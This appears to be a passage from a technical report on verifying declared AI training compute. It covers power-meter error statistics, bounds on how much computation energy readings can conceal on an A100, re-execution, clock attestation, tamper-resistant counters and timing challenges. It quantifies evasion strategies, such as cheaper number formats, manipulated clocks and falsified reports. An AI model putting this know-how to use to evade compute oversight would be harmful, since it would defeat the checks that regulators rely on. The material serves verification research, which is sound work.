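Suppose the verifier compares the 6 MW computing load with readings at the hall feeds. Let $\sigma_m$ be the standard deviation of the meter error and $\sigma_p$ that of the prediction error. If the two are independent, the standard deviation of the discrepancy is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_p^2}.$$

The verifier then has to choose how large a discrepancy should raise an alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of $2.33\,\sigma$ will flag an honest operator 1% of the time.

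A hidden load exactly as large as the threshold would raise the alarm only half the time, since errors are as likely to lower the discrepancy as to raise it. To be detected 95% of the time, the load must exceed the threshold by another $1.645\,\sigma$. The smallest excess the verifier can rely on is therefore

$$\Delta_{\min} = (2.33 + 1.645)\,\sigma \approx 3.98\,\sqrt{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_p^2}.$$

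With a meter error of 0.05 MW and a prediction error of 0.15 MW, $\sigma$ is 0.158 MW, the alarm threshold is 0.37 MW and $\Delta_{\min}$ is 0.63 MW. About 630 accelerators draw that much power at full load. If the hidden work ran on declared accelerators that were supposed to be idle, it would take almost 790 of them to add 0.63 MW, because the prediction already includes 0.2 kW of idle power for each.

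The 300 kW excess would not raise an alarm in this case. A real hidden load of that size would raise one only about a third of the time.

The table shows how the result depends on the two errors. The last row uses the mean error of 11.4% that Newkirk and colleagues found when they predicted the power of single servers. That error is probably too high for a whole facility, where some of the servers' errors cancel out.

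| Meter error | Prediction error | Smallest reliable excess | Accelerators at full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 MW | 0.15 MW | 0.63 MW | 630 |
| None | 0.15 MW | 0.60 MW | 600 |
| 0.05 MW | 0.05 MW | 0.28 MW | 280 |
| 0.05 MW | 0.68 MW | 2.7 MW | 2,700 |

Prediction error limits the check much more than meter error does. A perfect meter would lower the smallest excess the check can reliably detect by only about 5%, while cutting the prediction error to 0.05 MW would lower it by more than half. With that smaller prediction error, a hidden load of 300 kW would raise the alarm about 97% of the time.

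By the same formula, the hall feed is a better place for the main check than the grid connection. At the grid connection, cooling raises the prediction error from 0.15 MW to 0.18 MW. If the PUE is also uncertain by 0.05, that adds an error of 0.3 MW. The smallest excess the site meter can reliably detect is then 1.4 MW, enough to run and cool almost 1,200 accelerators.

The verifier could improve the prediction by calibrating it on site. It would measure the hall's power while the servers are idle and again while they run a known job, then use those readings to predict the power for the declared work. This would replace the assumed idle power with a measured value. It would also cancel much of the meter's bias, since the same meter would take both sets of readings. The calibration is reliable only if the servers behave the same way afterwards, but an operator can deliberately change the energy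 per operation.

The normal distribution and the 1% false-alarm rate also need care. Because most of the error is bias, an honest operator whose servers use unusually high power could exceed the threshold every month, so twelve alarms in a year would be no stronger evidence than one. Errors with a common cause add up directly instead of partly canceling, which makes $\sigma$ larger than the formula gives.

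At 40% utilization, 630 hidden accelerators would perform about $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations in 30 days, enough to train GPT-3 twice. They would need almost 13 years to reach $10^{26}$ operations. An operator could hide more accelerators at a larger site, because most of these errors grow with the load. With the same percentage errors, the operator of a facility with a 100 MW computing load could hide about 10.5 MW, enough to run 10,500 accelerators. Those accelerators would reach $10^{26}$ operations in about nine months.

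## How much hidden computation an energy total can conceal

The alarm threshold in the example allows for honest errors in the prediction. But an operator also influences how much energy each operation takes, so it may be able to run undeclared work without relying on those errors or pushing the meter reading above the expected value.

An energy total can conceal computation because, in the power equation $P(t) = r(t)\,F(t) + P_0(t)$, the rate $F$ can rise without changing the reading if the energy per operation $r$ falls. In the example, the verifier expects the $5.2 \times 10^{24}$ declared operations to use 2 pJ each, drawing 4 MW on top of the idle power. If the chips needed only 1.1 pJ per operation, the same 4 MW would be enough for $9.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Even a perfectly accurate meter would read 6 MW in both cases.

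Kimpson and colleagues calculated a bound on this ambiguity, $\beta$, which is the largest amount of hidden compute that an energy reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. For a single A100, they conclude that the worst-case $\beta$ lies between 0.41 and 1.16 if the verifier has only a power meter and a check on the declared number format. In that worst case, an operator could hide computation equal to at least 41% of the chip's capacity in the declared format, and possibly more than 100%.

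The calculation uses only the total energy over a period. If the energy per operation and the overhead can change freely from moment to moment, the shape of the power trace adds no information about the number of operations, though it may still show what kind of work ran.

### What changes the energy per operation

A chip computes by switching transistors, and each switch charges or discharges a tiny electrical load. The energy of an operation depends on how much circuitry switches and on the square of the supply voltage. Kimpson and colleagues write it as a product of four factors:

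$$r \approx \kappa \cdot \alpha \cdot C_{\text{eff}} \cdot V^2$$

Here $\kappa$ depends on the number format, since wider numbers need more circuitry. The factor $\alpha$ is the share of that circuitry that changes state, which depends on the data values. $C_{\text{eff}}$ reflects memory locality, or how far data must travel inside the chip or to its main memory, and $V$ is the voltage. Clock speed does not appear in the formula because a faster clock only makes the same switching happen sooner. It still affects energy indirectly, because chips raise the voltage to run faster.

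The researchers measured three of these factors on an A100. Their test program multiplied 2,048 by 2,048 matrices, so they knew from the dimensions that each multiplication took about 17 billion operations. They tested all 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of data and two memory arrangements. The data ranged from all zeros to values chosen to make the circuits switch as much as possible. In one memory arrangement, the chip reused the same matrices, so they could mostly stay in its fast on-chip memory. In the other, it kept fetching different ones from main memory.

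To find the effect of one factor, the researchers held the other two fixed and divided the highest energy per operation by the lowest. The table gives the median of those ratios.

| Factor | Range tested | Change in energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 8-bit integers to 32-bit floating-point numbers | 13.5-fold |
| Data values | Zeros to values that cause heavy switching | 1.88-fold |
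| Memory locality | On-chip memory to main memory | 1.04-fold |
| Voltage | Not tested | About 1.5-fold, assumed |

The three measured ratios multiply to 26.5, close to the 24.8-fold difference between the least and most energy-intensive of the 60 combinations. This suggests that the factors act almost independently.

Locality had little effect because a chip multiplying large matrices uses each number it fetches in many operations. Accessing main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as accessing on-chip memory. Kimpson and colleagues therefore expect locality to have a much larger effect when a chip does little arithmetic per memory access, as is often the case in inference with small batches.

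Other researchers have also found that a chip's power draw depends on the values it multiplies. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) reports that an A100 drew up to 67% more power for the same matrix multiplication when the data changed. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) found that the H800, a close relative of the H100, drew less than 200 W when multiplying zeros but quickly reached its 350 W limit with random numbers.

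Kimpson and colleagues assume that a verifier can confirm the declared number format. Doing so eliminates the largest source of variation in energy per operation. For declared work in a 16-bit format, the energy then ranges only from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation, a factor of two.

### From spare energy to hidden operations

The derivation compares an honest operator whose chips use as much energy as they plausibly could with a cheating operator whose chips use as little as possible. Suppose the verifier monitors a machine for a period $T$ and knows that it performed $C_{\text{dec}}$ declared operations. Each of them took between $r_{\text{lo}}$ and $r_{\text{hi}}$ joules, and the overhead energy was between $E_{0,\text{lo}}$ and $E_{0,\text{hi}}$. The most that an honest operator could have used is

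$$E_{\text{honest}} = r_{\text{hi}}\, C_{\text{dec}} + E_{0,\text{hi}}.$$

If the verifier raised an alarm below this level, it would accuse some honest operators. Now suppose the cheating operator also ran $C_{\text{hid}}$ hidden operations, each of which added at least $r_{\text{hid}}$ joules. The least it could have used is

$$E_{\text{cheating}} = r_{\text{lo}}\, C_{\text{dec}} + E_{0,\text{lo}} + r_{\text{hid}}\, C_{\text{hid}}.$$

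The hidden work escapes notice as long as $E_{\text{cheating}}$ is no larger than $E_{\text{honest}}$. Solving for the number of hidden operations gives

$$C_{\text{hid}} \le \frac{(r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}})\, C_{\text{dec}} + \Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hid}}},$$

where $\Delta E_0 = E_{0,\text{hi}} - E_{0,\text{lo}}$ is the width of the overhead range. The numerator is the energy the verifier cannot account for, and dividing by $r_{\text{hid}}$ converts it into operations.

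The next step is to divide both sides by $C_{\text{max}}$, the number of operations the machine could have done in the period at its peak speed in the declared format. Let $h = C_{\text{dec}}/C_{\text{max}}$ be the declared utilization. The limit set by energy, which Kimpson and colleagues call $\beta_{\text{en}}$, is then a straight line:

$$\beta_{\text{en}}(h) = s\,h + b, \qquad s = \frac{r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{hid}}}, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hid}}\, C_{\text{max}}}.$$

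The slope $s$ comes from uncertainty about the declared work, so the more work an operator declares, the more energy it can divert. The constant $b$ comes from uncertainty about the overhead and applies even if the operator declares nothing. Both $\Delta E_0$ and $C_{\text{max}}$ grow in proportion to the monitoring period $T$, so $T$ cancels out of the formula, and monitoring for a year instead of a month would not reduce the hidden fraction.

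Hidden work also needs time on the chip. At peak speed, the declared work takes up a fraction $h$ of the period and leaves $1-h$ free. If the hidden work uses a format that runs $\gamma$ times as fast as the declared one, it can amount to at most $(1-h)\gamma$ of the machine's capacity. The bound is the smaller of the two limits:

$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\,s\,h + b,\ (1-h)\,\gamma\,\right].$$

The energy limit rises as the operator declares more work, and the time limit falls, so a graph of $\beta(h)$ looks like a tent. Since the operator decides how much work to declare, a verifier has to assume the peak, where the two limits are equal. Setting $sh + b = (1-h)\gamma$ gives

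$$h^* = \frac{\gamma - b}{s + \gamma}, \qquad \beta^* = \gamma\,\frac{s+b}{s+\gamma}.$$

These formulas hold if $b$ is smaller than $\gamma$. Otherwise, the overhead alone leaves enough spare energy for hidden work to fill the whole machine, and the worst case is $\beta^* = \gamma$ with no declared work.

### Measuring the overhead and the cost of added work

The formula needs two more measurements, the first of which is the overhead range. The idle readings of 62.9 to 96.2 W came from 25 recordings of an A100 in five states. Kimpson and colleagues extended this range by 5% at each end to allow for errors in the chip's sensor, which gave 59.8 to 101.0 W, a width of 41.2 W.

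Using the median for each state would have given a width of 23.9 W. The researchers kept the brief peak after a heavy job because an operator can leave a chip in that state, and a power meter does not show which idle state the chip is in.

The other measurement is $r_{\text{hid}}$, the energy that one more operation adds to the total. Dividing a chip's energy use by its number of operations would overstate $r_{\text{hid}}$, because the chip uses some energy even when idle. The researchers therefore ran a series of ten-second tests. In each test, the chip did the same 16-bit work, then a varying amount of extra work, and then idled for the remaining time. They plotted energy used against the number of extra operations and took the slope as $r_{\text{hid}}$.

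Each extra operation added 0.53 pJ with 8-bit integers and 0.77 pJ with 16-bit numbers. Kimpson and colleagues use the lower 95% confidence limits, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ, in the bound. Simple division would have given figures 0.26 and 0.39 pJ higher than the measured 0.53 and 0.77 pJ, overstating the energy of each hidden operation by about 50%.

All the extra work consisted of multiplying zeros, which uses little energy but produces nothing useful. Real training would use more energy per operation. The bound still uses the low figure because the verifier does not know what the hidden work is, and a figure that is too high would understate how much computation could be hidden.

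### The bound for an A100

The remaining inputs are the chip's peak speeds. NVIDIA's specifications for the A100 list 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit integers, so $\gamma$ is 2 if the declared work is 16-bit and the hidden work is 8-bit.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $r_{\text{lo}}$, $r_{\text{hi}}$ | Lowest and highest energy per declared 16-bit operation | 1.10 and 2.19 pJ |
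| $\Delta E_0 / T$ | Width of the overhead range, as power | 41.2 W |
| $r_{\text{hid}}$ | Least energy added by one hidden 8-bit operation | 0.51 pJ |
| $C_{\text{max}} / T$ | Peak speed in the declared format | $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ per second |
| $\gamma$ | Speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one | 2 |

The slope and the constant are

$$s = \frac{2.19 - 1.10}{0.51} \approx 2.14, \qquad b = \frac{41.2}{0.51 \times 10^{-12} \times 3.12 \times 10^{14}} \approx 0.26,$$

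and the worst case is

$$\beta^* = 2 \times \frac{2.14 + 0.26}{2.14 + 2} \approx 1.16 \quad \text{at} \quad h^* = \frac{2 - 0.26}{2.14 + 2} \approx 0.42.$$

At 42% utilization, the chip does about $1.31 \times 10^{14}$ declared operations a second. The most and least efficient ways of doing them differ by 143 W, and the overhead range adds 41 W. At 0.51 pJ per operation, the total of 184 W could power $3.6 \times 10^{14}$ hidden operations a second, which is 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak. The chip has just enough time for them, since it can spend the remaining 58% of each second on 8-bit work at twice the 16-bit speed. So $\beta$ can be larger than 1 even though the chip never exceeds its peak speed in either format.

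The next table shows how the bound changes with the amount of declared work.

| Declared utilization | Energy limit | Time limit | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At 100% utilization, the declared work fills all the time and $\beta$ is zero. But $h$ compares the declared work with the chip's peak speed, so a chip that is busy all month with work that reaches 40% of its peak counts as only 40% utilized. The formula treats the other 60% of its time as free, because the operator might have found a way to run the declared work faster.

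Most of the ambiguity comes from how much energy the declared work uses. Even if the verifier knew the overhead exactly, $b$ would be zero and $\beta^*$ would still be 1.03.

### If the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers

If the verifier is sure that any hidden work would use a 16-bit format, each hidden operation adds at least 0.76 pJ instead of 0.51. Hidden work also runs no faster than declared work, so $\gamma$ is 1. With these values, $s$ is 1.43, $b$ is 0.17 and $\beta^*$ is 0.66, at a declared utilization of 34%.

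Kimpson and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption for an operator secretly training a frontier model. They argue that such training is very likely to use 16-bit numbers, and that training from scratch with 8-bit integers is not a viable way to reach the capabilities the operator wants.

There is some evidence against them. In *Jetfire*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, with 8-bit integers and got accuracy comparable to 16-bit training. But a standard transformer block trained only 1.42 times as fast as with 16-bit numbers, while the chip specifications suggest it would train twice as fast. With $\gamma$ at 1.42 and the other 8-bit figures unchanged, $\beta^*$ would be about 0.96.

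Newer chips make the assumption harder to defend, because they also support 4-bit numbers. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured the B200, which is two generations newer than the A100, at about 7,700 trillion 4-bit operations a second, four times its 16-bit speed. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes training a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in a 4-bit format, with results close to those of 8-bit training. By the usual rule of thumb, that run took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations, less than a hundredth of the $10^{26}$ threshold. It is not yet clear that the method works for much larger models. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares several ways of training in 4-bit formats, but it covers only medium-sized models and does not settle the question for larger production runs.

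Nobody has published the energy ranges needed to calculate $\beta^*$ for a B200. If $\gamma$ were 4 and every other figure were the same as for the A100, $\beta^*$ would rise from 1.16 to 1.56. It would be higher still if 4-bit operations also took less energy than 8-bit ones.

### Why the true value lies between 0.41 and 1.16

The figure of 1.16 assumes the conditions most favorable to the operator. The declared and hidden work each use as little energy as possible and the overhead is at its lowest, all at the same time on the same chip. Kimpson and colleagues measured each of these extremes separately and did not show that a single run can reach all of them. If no run can, the true worst case is below 1.16.

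An experiment on a real chip tested how much work could be hidden. Each test run contained hidden work but was designed to match the total energy of an honest run with the same declared work. A run passed if its energy was no more than three standard deviations above the average of the honest runs. The largest hidden load that passed was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, and even the repetition that used the most energy stayed just under the limit. Because a real chip did this, the true worst case is at least 0.41.

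For the amount of declared work in that run, the formula gives a bound of 0.72, so part of the gap between 0.41 and 1.16 exists because the experiment did not run at the worst-case utilization. The rest exists because the run did not reach any of the three energy extremes and the researchers' programs ran well below the chip's published speeds. The programs reached 247 trillion 16-bit operations and 308 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which makes $\gamma$ only 1.25. With those speeds in the formula, $\beta^*$ would be 0.91.

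A more skilled operator could probably do better. In *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis*, simple test loops on an A100 reached over 95% of the published peak in both formats. Real workloads also have to move data, so they will be slower, but a state with good engineers should be able to get closer to the peak than the 49% that the researchers' 8-bit program reached. A verifier is therefore safer using the published speeds, even though they probably overstate how much computation an operator could hide.

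The figure of 0.41 comes from one team's attempt. A better-optimized attempt might hide more, so 0.41 is not an estimate of the most an operator could hide.

### The ambiguity at the scale of the example facility

The example facility could perform $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 30 days. If the A100 results applied to each of its 10,000 accelerators, the two ends of the range would be

$$0.41 \times 2.6 \times 10^{25} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25} \quad \text{and} \quad 1.16 \times 2.6 \times 10^{25} \approx 3.0 \times 10^{25}$$

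hidden operations a month. At the lower rate, the operator would reach $10^{26}$ operations in a little over nine months, and at the higher rate in less than three and a half.

This is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues give no bound for more than one chip and leave the calculation for a whole facility as an open question. Each chip has its own capacity and utilization, and the operator can choose how to distribute the declared work among chips and formats. The chips also share power supplies and cooling, which makes the overhead harder to determine.

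The facility's declared work is also below the worst case. It uses 20% of the facility's capacity, and at that utilization the bound is 0.69, which would be about $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations a month.

These amounts are far larger than the $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations that 630 accelerators could perform in a month in the earlier calculation of the smallest reliable excess. That calculation used a prediction error of 0.15 MW, which might be realistic for an operator that runs its declared work in the usual way. But if the operator can choose any energy use between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per declared operation, the power drawn by the declared work in the example could vary by about 2.2 MW. The statistical threshold therefore protects against hidden work added to an ordinary workload, but it does little against an operator that has prepared its declared work to conceal the additional power use.

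### How far the A100 results apply

All the energy measurements come from one model of A100 in one computing cluster. When the researchers repeated the main measurements on three more of these chips, the results agreed within 2–3%, so differences between individual chips are probably not a serious problem. Other chip models could differ much more. An operation's speed may also depend on the data, which the formula does not take into account. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that one kind of matrix multiplication took 39% less time on a B300, a newer NVIDIA chip, when one of the matrices was all zeros. That was a single test without power readings, but if the effect is common, using data that takes less energy to process could free up time as well as energy.

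Even for the A100, 0.51 pJ may not be the least energy a hidden operation can use. The test loops in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* performed 3.41 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, or 0.29 pJ each, including idle power. A hidden training run could not use so little energy per operation, because the loops repeated a single instruction billions of times and did almost none of the data movement that useful work requires. But the 0.51 pJ figure comes from multiplying zeros, which is not useful work either. Applying the same worst-case reasoning to 0.29 pJ would give a $\beta^*$ of about 1.5.

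NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for the A100's energy counter and does not document whether the counter has the same gaps that Yang and colleagues found in the chip's power sensor. Such gaps should matter little in the test of the 60 combinations, because the chip did the same thing continuously for about a second and a half at a time. A constant bias is more of a concern, but it would mostly cancel out of $s$ because it would change the energy range of the declared work and the energy used by hidden work by the same percentage.

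In practice, the verifier would read an outside meter, which would have its own errors and would also measure conversion losses and perhaps cooling. These would widen the overhead range but have little effect on the worst case, because overhead contributes so little to it. Another 10 W of uncertainty per chip would raise $\beta^*$ from 1.16 to 1.19. The cautious meter error of 50 kW in the example is only 5 W per chip.

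Clock speed is a more serious gap because the researchers could not set it on the cluster. The A100 stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz throughout the test of the 60 combinations. The researchers also could not measure the effect of voltage, so they estimated it from typical chip voltages, which vary by about 10% in either direction. This gives a factor of $(1.1/0.9)^2 \approx 1.5$, which the 1.16 does not include.

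Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026), in *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*, did vary the clock speed on a single model of chip. Training the language model Llama 3 below the maximum clock speed used up to 22% less energy and took 18% longer. An operator that controls the clock could therefore make its declared work more energy-efficient than any of the 16-bit work Kimpson and colleagues measured, and perhaps its hidden work too. The slower chips would have less time left for hidden work, which would offset part of the gain. Kimpson and colleagues expect the energy limit to rise overall, so 1.16 is an upper limit only for chips that run near the clock speeds they recorded.

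## What attested clocks and re-run workloads add to the meter reading

The worst-case bound of 1.16 applies to a verifier that has only a power meter and a check on the number format. A verifier could also re-run some of the declared work, have the chips report their own state, and make assumptions about what an operator would want to hide. Kimpson and colleagues add such restrictions one at a time and recalculate $\beta^*$, the worst-case ambiguity, after each. Each row of the table keeps the restrictions in the rows above it.

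| Restriction | Change in the calculation | Evidence or assumption | $\beta^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter and format check | Starting point | Evidence | 1.16 |
| Re-execute the declared work | Uncertainty per declared operation falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | Evidence, if the verifier knows the clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work resembles measured transformer blocks | Least energy per hidden operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | Assumption about the cheater | 0.071 |
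| Overhead is that of a working chip | Overhead range narrows from 41.2 to 31.3 W | Assumption about how the cheater uses the chip | 0.059 |
| A trusted sensor reports the overhead | Overhead range narrows to 8.5 W | Evidence | 0.030 |

### Running the declared work again

Re-execution can confirm that the declared work ran and lets the verifier measure the energy it takes. A verifier with only a meter and a format check has to allow for 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per declared 16-bit operation, partly because it does not know what data the chips multiplied. Re-execution uses the same data, so the verifier can replace this range with a measurement.

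Some uncertainty remains because the verifier's chips are not the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the measured energy could be off by 0.05 pJ per operation. The slope in their formula then falls to $s = 0.05/0.51 \approx 0.10$, while the overhead constant $b$ stays at 0.26:

$$\beta^* = 2 \times \frac{0.10 + 0.26}{0.10 + 2} \approx 0.34.$$

The result is sensitive to that assumption. The 2–3% differences they measured between A100s of the same model correspond to an error of 0.02–0.04 pJ, which gives a $\beta^*$ of 0.29–0.32. An error of 0.2 pJ, their figure for hardware from different vendors, raises $\beta^*$ to 0.54. They did not measure the error across chip generations, firmware versions or cooling systems, so the verifier should use the same model of chip as the operator. An attestation helps because it gives the hardware model and firmware version. Even a perfect match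 would leave a $\beta^*$ of 0.26, since re-execution does not reduce the uncertainty about overhead.

If the A100 figures applied to the example facility, re-execution would lower the bound from 0.69 to 0.28 at the facility's declared utilization of 20%. The most the operator could hide in a month would fall from $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to about $7 \times 10^{24}$.

Re-running all 37 trillion declared tokens would take a cluster about half the size of the facility, so the verifier would have to work with samples. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the statistics. If a fraction $p$ of the declared jobs is false and every check of a false job exposes it, $n$ random checks will find at least one with probability

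$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

About 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsified 1% of its jobs, and 3,000 give the same chance if it falsified 0.1%. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data center. To estimate average energy use as well, the sample would need to represent the full mix of jobs and batch sizes.

Repeating a workload exactly requires detailed records, because chips round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. Cankaya's list of what to record includes the chip model, the exact weights, how the model is divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size of every forward pass. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference, and the verifier also needs it to predict energy use. With these records, a verifier could reproduce the arithmetic on a different kind of processor, but it could not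 measure the workload's energy use that way.

Baker and colleagues warn that the verifier's own cluster may contain chips with hidden backdoors. Cankaya would address this by hiding the operator's claimed result from the machine that repeats the work and having a much simpler, trusted device compare the two results. A compromised machine then couldn't copy the expected answer, but it could still compute correctly while wasting power, which would make the declared work seem to need more energy than it does.

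### Why the clock speed matters

Re-execution lowers $\beta^*$ to 0.34 only if the verifier knows what clock speed the operator's chips ran at. A slower clock allows a lower voltage, and Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the usual range of voltages changes the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5.

Suppose the verifier re-runs the declared work at a high clock speed and measures 2.19 pJ per operation. If the operator's chips ran more slowly, they may have used only 1.46 pJ per operation. The uncertainty is then 0.73 pJ instead of 0.05, and the formula gives a $\beta^*$ just under 1. The operator could still hide almost as much computation as the machine could do in the whole period, so re-running the work would have helped the verifier very little.

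Kimpson and colleagues describe three ways to establish the clock speed, none of which a verifier can deploy today:

- **Signed reports.** The chips could attest their own clock speed, but this requires a tamper-resistant path from the sensor to the signature.
- **Fixed clocks.** The facility could lock all its chips to one speed as a matter of policy. The verifier would still need a way to confirm that the lock stayed on.
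- **An antenna.** A circuit that switches at a given frequency emits radio waves at that frequency and its multiples, so a sensor beside the rack might detect the clock from outside.

In a large hall, an antenna would pick up overlapping signals from many chips. The clock of the single A100 in the main energy test stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz. If thousands of chips kept to a similarly narrow range, they would all emit signals at nearly the same frequencies.

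Once the verifier knows the clock speed, it can look up the voltage in the chip's voltage-frequency table. This works only if the operator has not changed the table, which is another reason to check the firmware's attested hash. Kimpson and colleagues give no $\beta^*$ for a verifier that knows the clock but does not re-run the work, because they could not vary the clock in their experiments.

### Assumptions about hidden work and overhead

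The figure of 0.51 pJ per hidden operation comes from multiplying zeros, which is no use to an operator. For a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, converted most of its arithmetic to 8-bit integers and ran real text through it. Each added operation took 2.54 pJ in one configuration and 3.21 pJ in the other. At 2.53 pJ, the lower confidence limit, an operator gets only a fifth as many hidden operations from each spare joule as at 0.51 pJ, and $\beta^*$ falls to 0.071.

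No instrument can confirm this figure for work the verifier cannot see. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that all useful computation takes this much energy. Their test ran text through a finished layer, but training also needs a backward pass. Their other measurements suggest that large 8-bit multiplications use about 1.5 pJ even with data that causes heavy switching. If hidden training came close to that, $\beta^*$ would be about 0.12.

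If the verifier instead assumes that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, $\beta^*$ after re-execution falls from 0.34 to 0.23. The verifier cannot combine this assumption with the transformer figure, because both replace the same 0.51 pJ in the formula.

The next step narrows the range for overhead. The original range included a cold chip with no program loaded, a state that never occurs when a chip spends the whole period on declared and hidden work. Keeping only the 15 idle recordings with a program and its data in memory reduces the range to 31.3 W and lowers $\beta^*$ to 0.059. This assumption is milder than the one about transformers, since the worst case already has hidden work filling all the remaining time. It also has a smaller effect, since applying it directly after re-execution would lower $\beta^*$ only from 0.34 to 0.28.

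Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining 0.059. If a trusted sensor on site measured overhead directly, only the sensor's tolerance of about 8.5 W would be left, and $\beta^*$ would be 0.030. The feed meter cannot replace this sensor because it measures overhead and computation together.

In the example facility, an operator hiding work at the rate of 0.030 would need more than ten years to reach $10^{26}$ operations. But that rate depends on both assumptions about the hidden work. Without them, the formula gives about 0.14 even with re-execution, a known clock speed and direct overhead readings, and the operator would need a little over two years.

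### Pairing signed reports with outside readings

If the verifier has both a signed report and an outside physical reading that the operator does not control, a false report also has to agree with that reading to go undetected.

| Signed quantity | Outside reading | What agreement would support | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip power | Feed meter | The reported watts are real | The power may be for undeclared work |
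| Clock speed | Electromagnetic emissions | The verifier has the right voltage and energy per operation | The antenna may pick up other chips |
| Utilization | Energy use | Chips reported as idle really are idle | A busy chip may be doing undeclared work |
| Job log | Re-execution | The declared jobs give the declared results | Other jobs may be missing from the log |

These pairings are mostly proposals, since NVIDIA's attestation reports contain none of the four quantities. The first is the easiest to try. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* describes checking a desktop GPU's reported power against a smart plug during 49 workloads, with timestamps matched to within half a second. The researchers ran the computer themselves and had no reason to falsify the readings. If a data center's owner might falsify them, the researchers require hardware that prevents the operator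 from altering the chip's counters or inserting false readings into the monitoring channel.

In the example facility, comparing the chips' own power reports with the hall meter could help locate the unexplained 300 kW. If the reports also add up to 300 kW more than predicted, the extra power is going to declared accelerators. If the meter shows the excess but the reports do not, the cause is probably other equipment, undeclared machines or false reports. The comparison would have to be precise, because a 5% bias shared by all the chip sensors would produce an error almost as large as the excess.

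Utilization gives a rougher check because it records how much of the time a chip is busy, not how many operations it performs. A rack of chips that reported being idle would still be suspicious if each drew 1 kW instead of the expected 0.2 kW.

### Tamper-resistant usage counters

More directly, each chip could count its operations and sign the total. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several components for this kind of reporting, including secure meters and monotonic counters, which can only go up. According to the paper, the hardware must withstand physical attacks by well-resourced parties, possibly including states.

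Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three designs:

- **Many small security blocks.** Each block controls part of the chip and has a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. But they would be spread across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.
- **A separate guarantee processor.** This processor would sit with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor all its instructions and data transfers. It is easier to protect physically, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published its effect on performance.
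- **Existing performance counters.** An H100 already counts operations, instructions and memory accesses, so this is the cheapest option. It is also the weakest against a hostile operator, because manufacturers designed these counters for debugging and made them accessible through firmware.

Ansari suggests using existing counters for cooperative companies under domestic rules, and enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. Operation counting as a whole is rated "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had the feature.

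A guarantee processor could record individual pieces of work as well as a total. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the processor issue receipts for these pieces and combine them into broader statements, so that the verifier doesn't have to see the details. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests checking the underlying records by reading parts of the chip's memory and recalculating a random sample of results. The second paper leaves open how well this would work against an operator that changes part of a job while it is running to make it look compliant.

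A meter would still be useful alongside such a counter. If an operator made the counter read too low, the uncounted operations would still use electricity, so the meter would show any understatement larger than the energy ambiguity.

### Timing challenges

Another way to learn what a chip is doing is to give it a puzzle and time the answer. Monfared and colleagues tested four kinds of puzzle that need no trusted firmware. They include a search through many random inputs, a set of large matrix multiplications, and a long calculation whose steps the chip must do in order. The answer comes late if the chip is already doing other work that uses the same circuits. On an H100, larger language models slowed the matrix puzzle more than smaller ones did.

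The fourth test checks what is in the chip's memory. The verifier fills much of the memory with random data that the operator cannot compress. At an unpredictable moment, it sends a fresh random number, which the chip must combine with the stored data to return a result. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. With 60 GB of data on an H100, this delayed the response by over 350 milliseconds. When the researchers loaded a language model with 72 billion parameters, the verifier could tell from the delay that part of the test data no longer fitted in the chip's memory.

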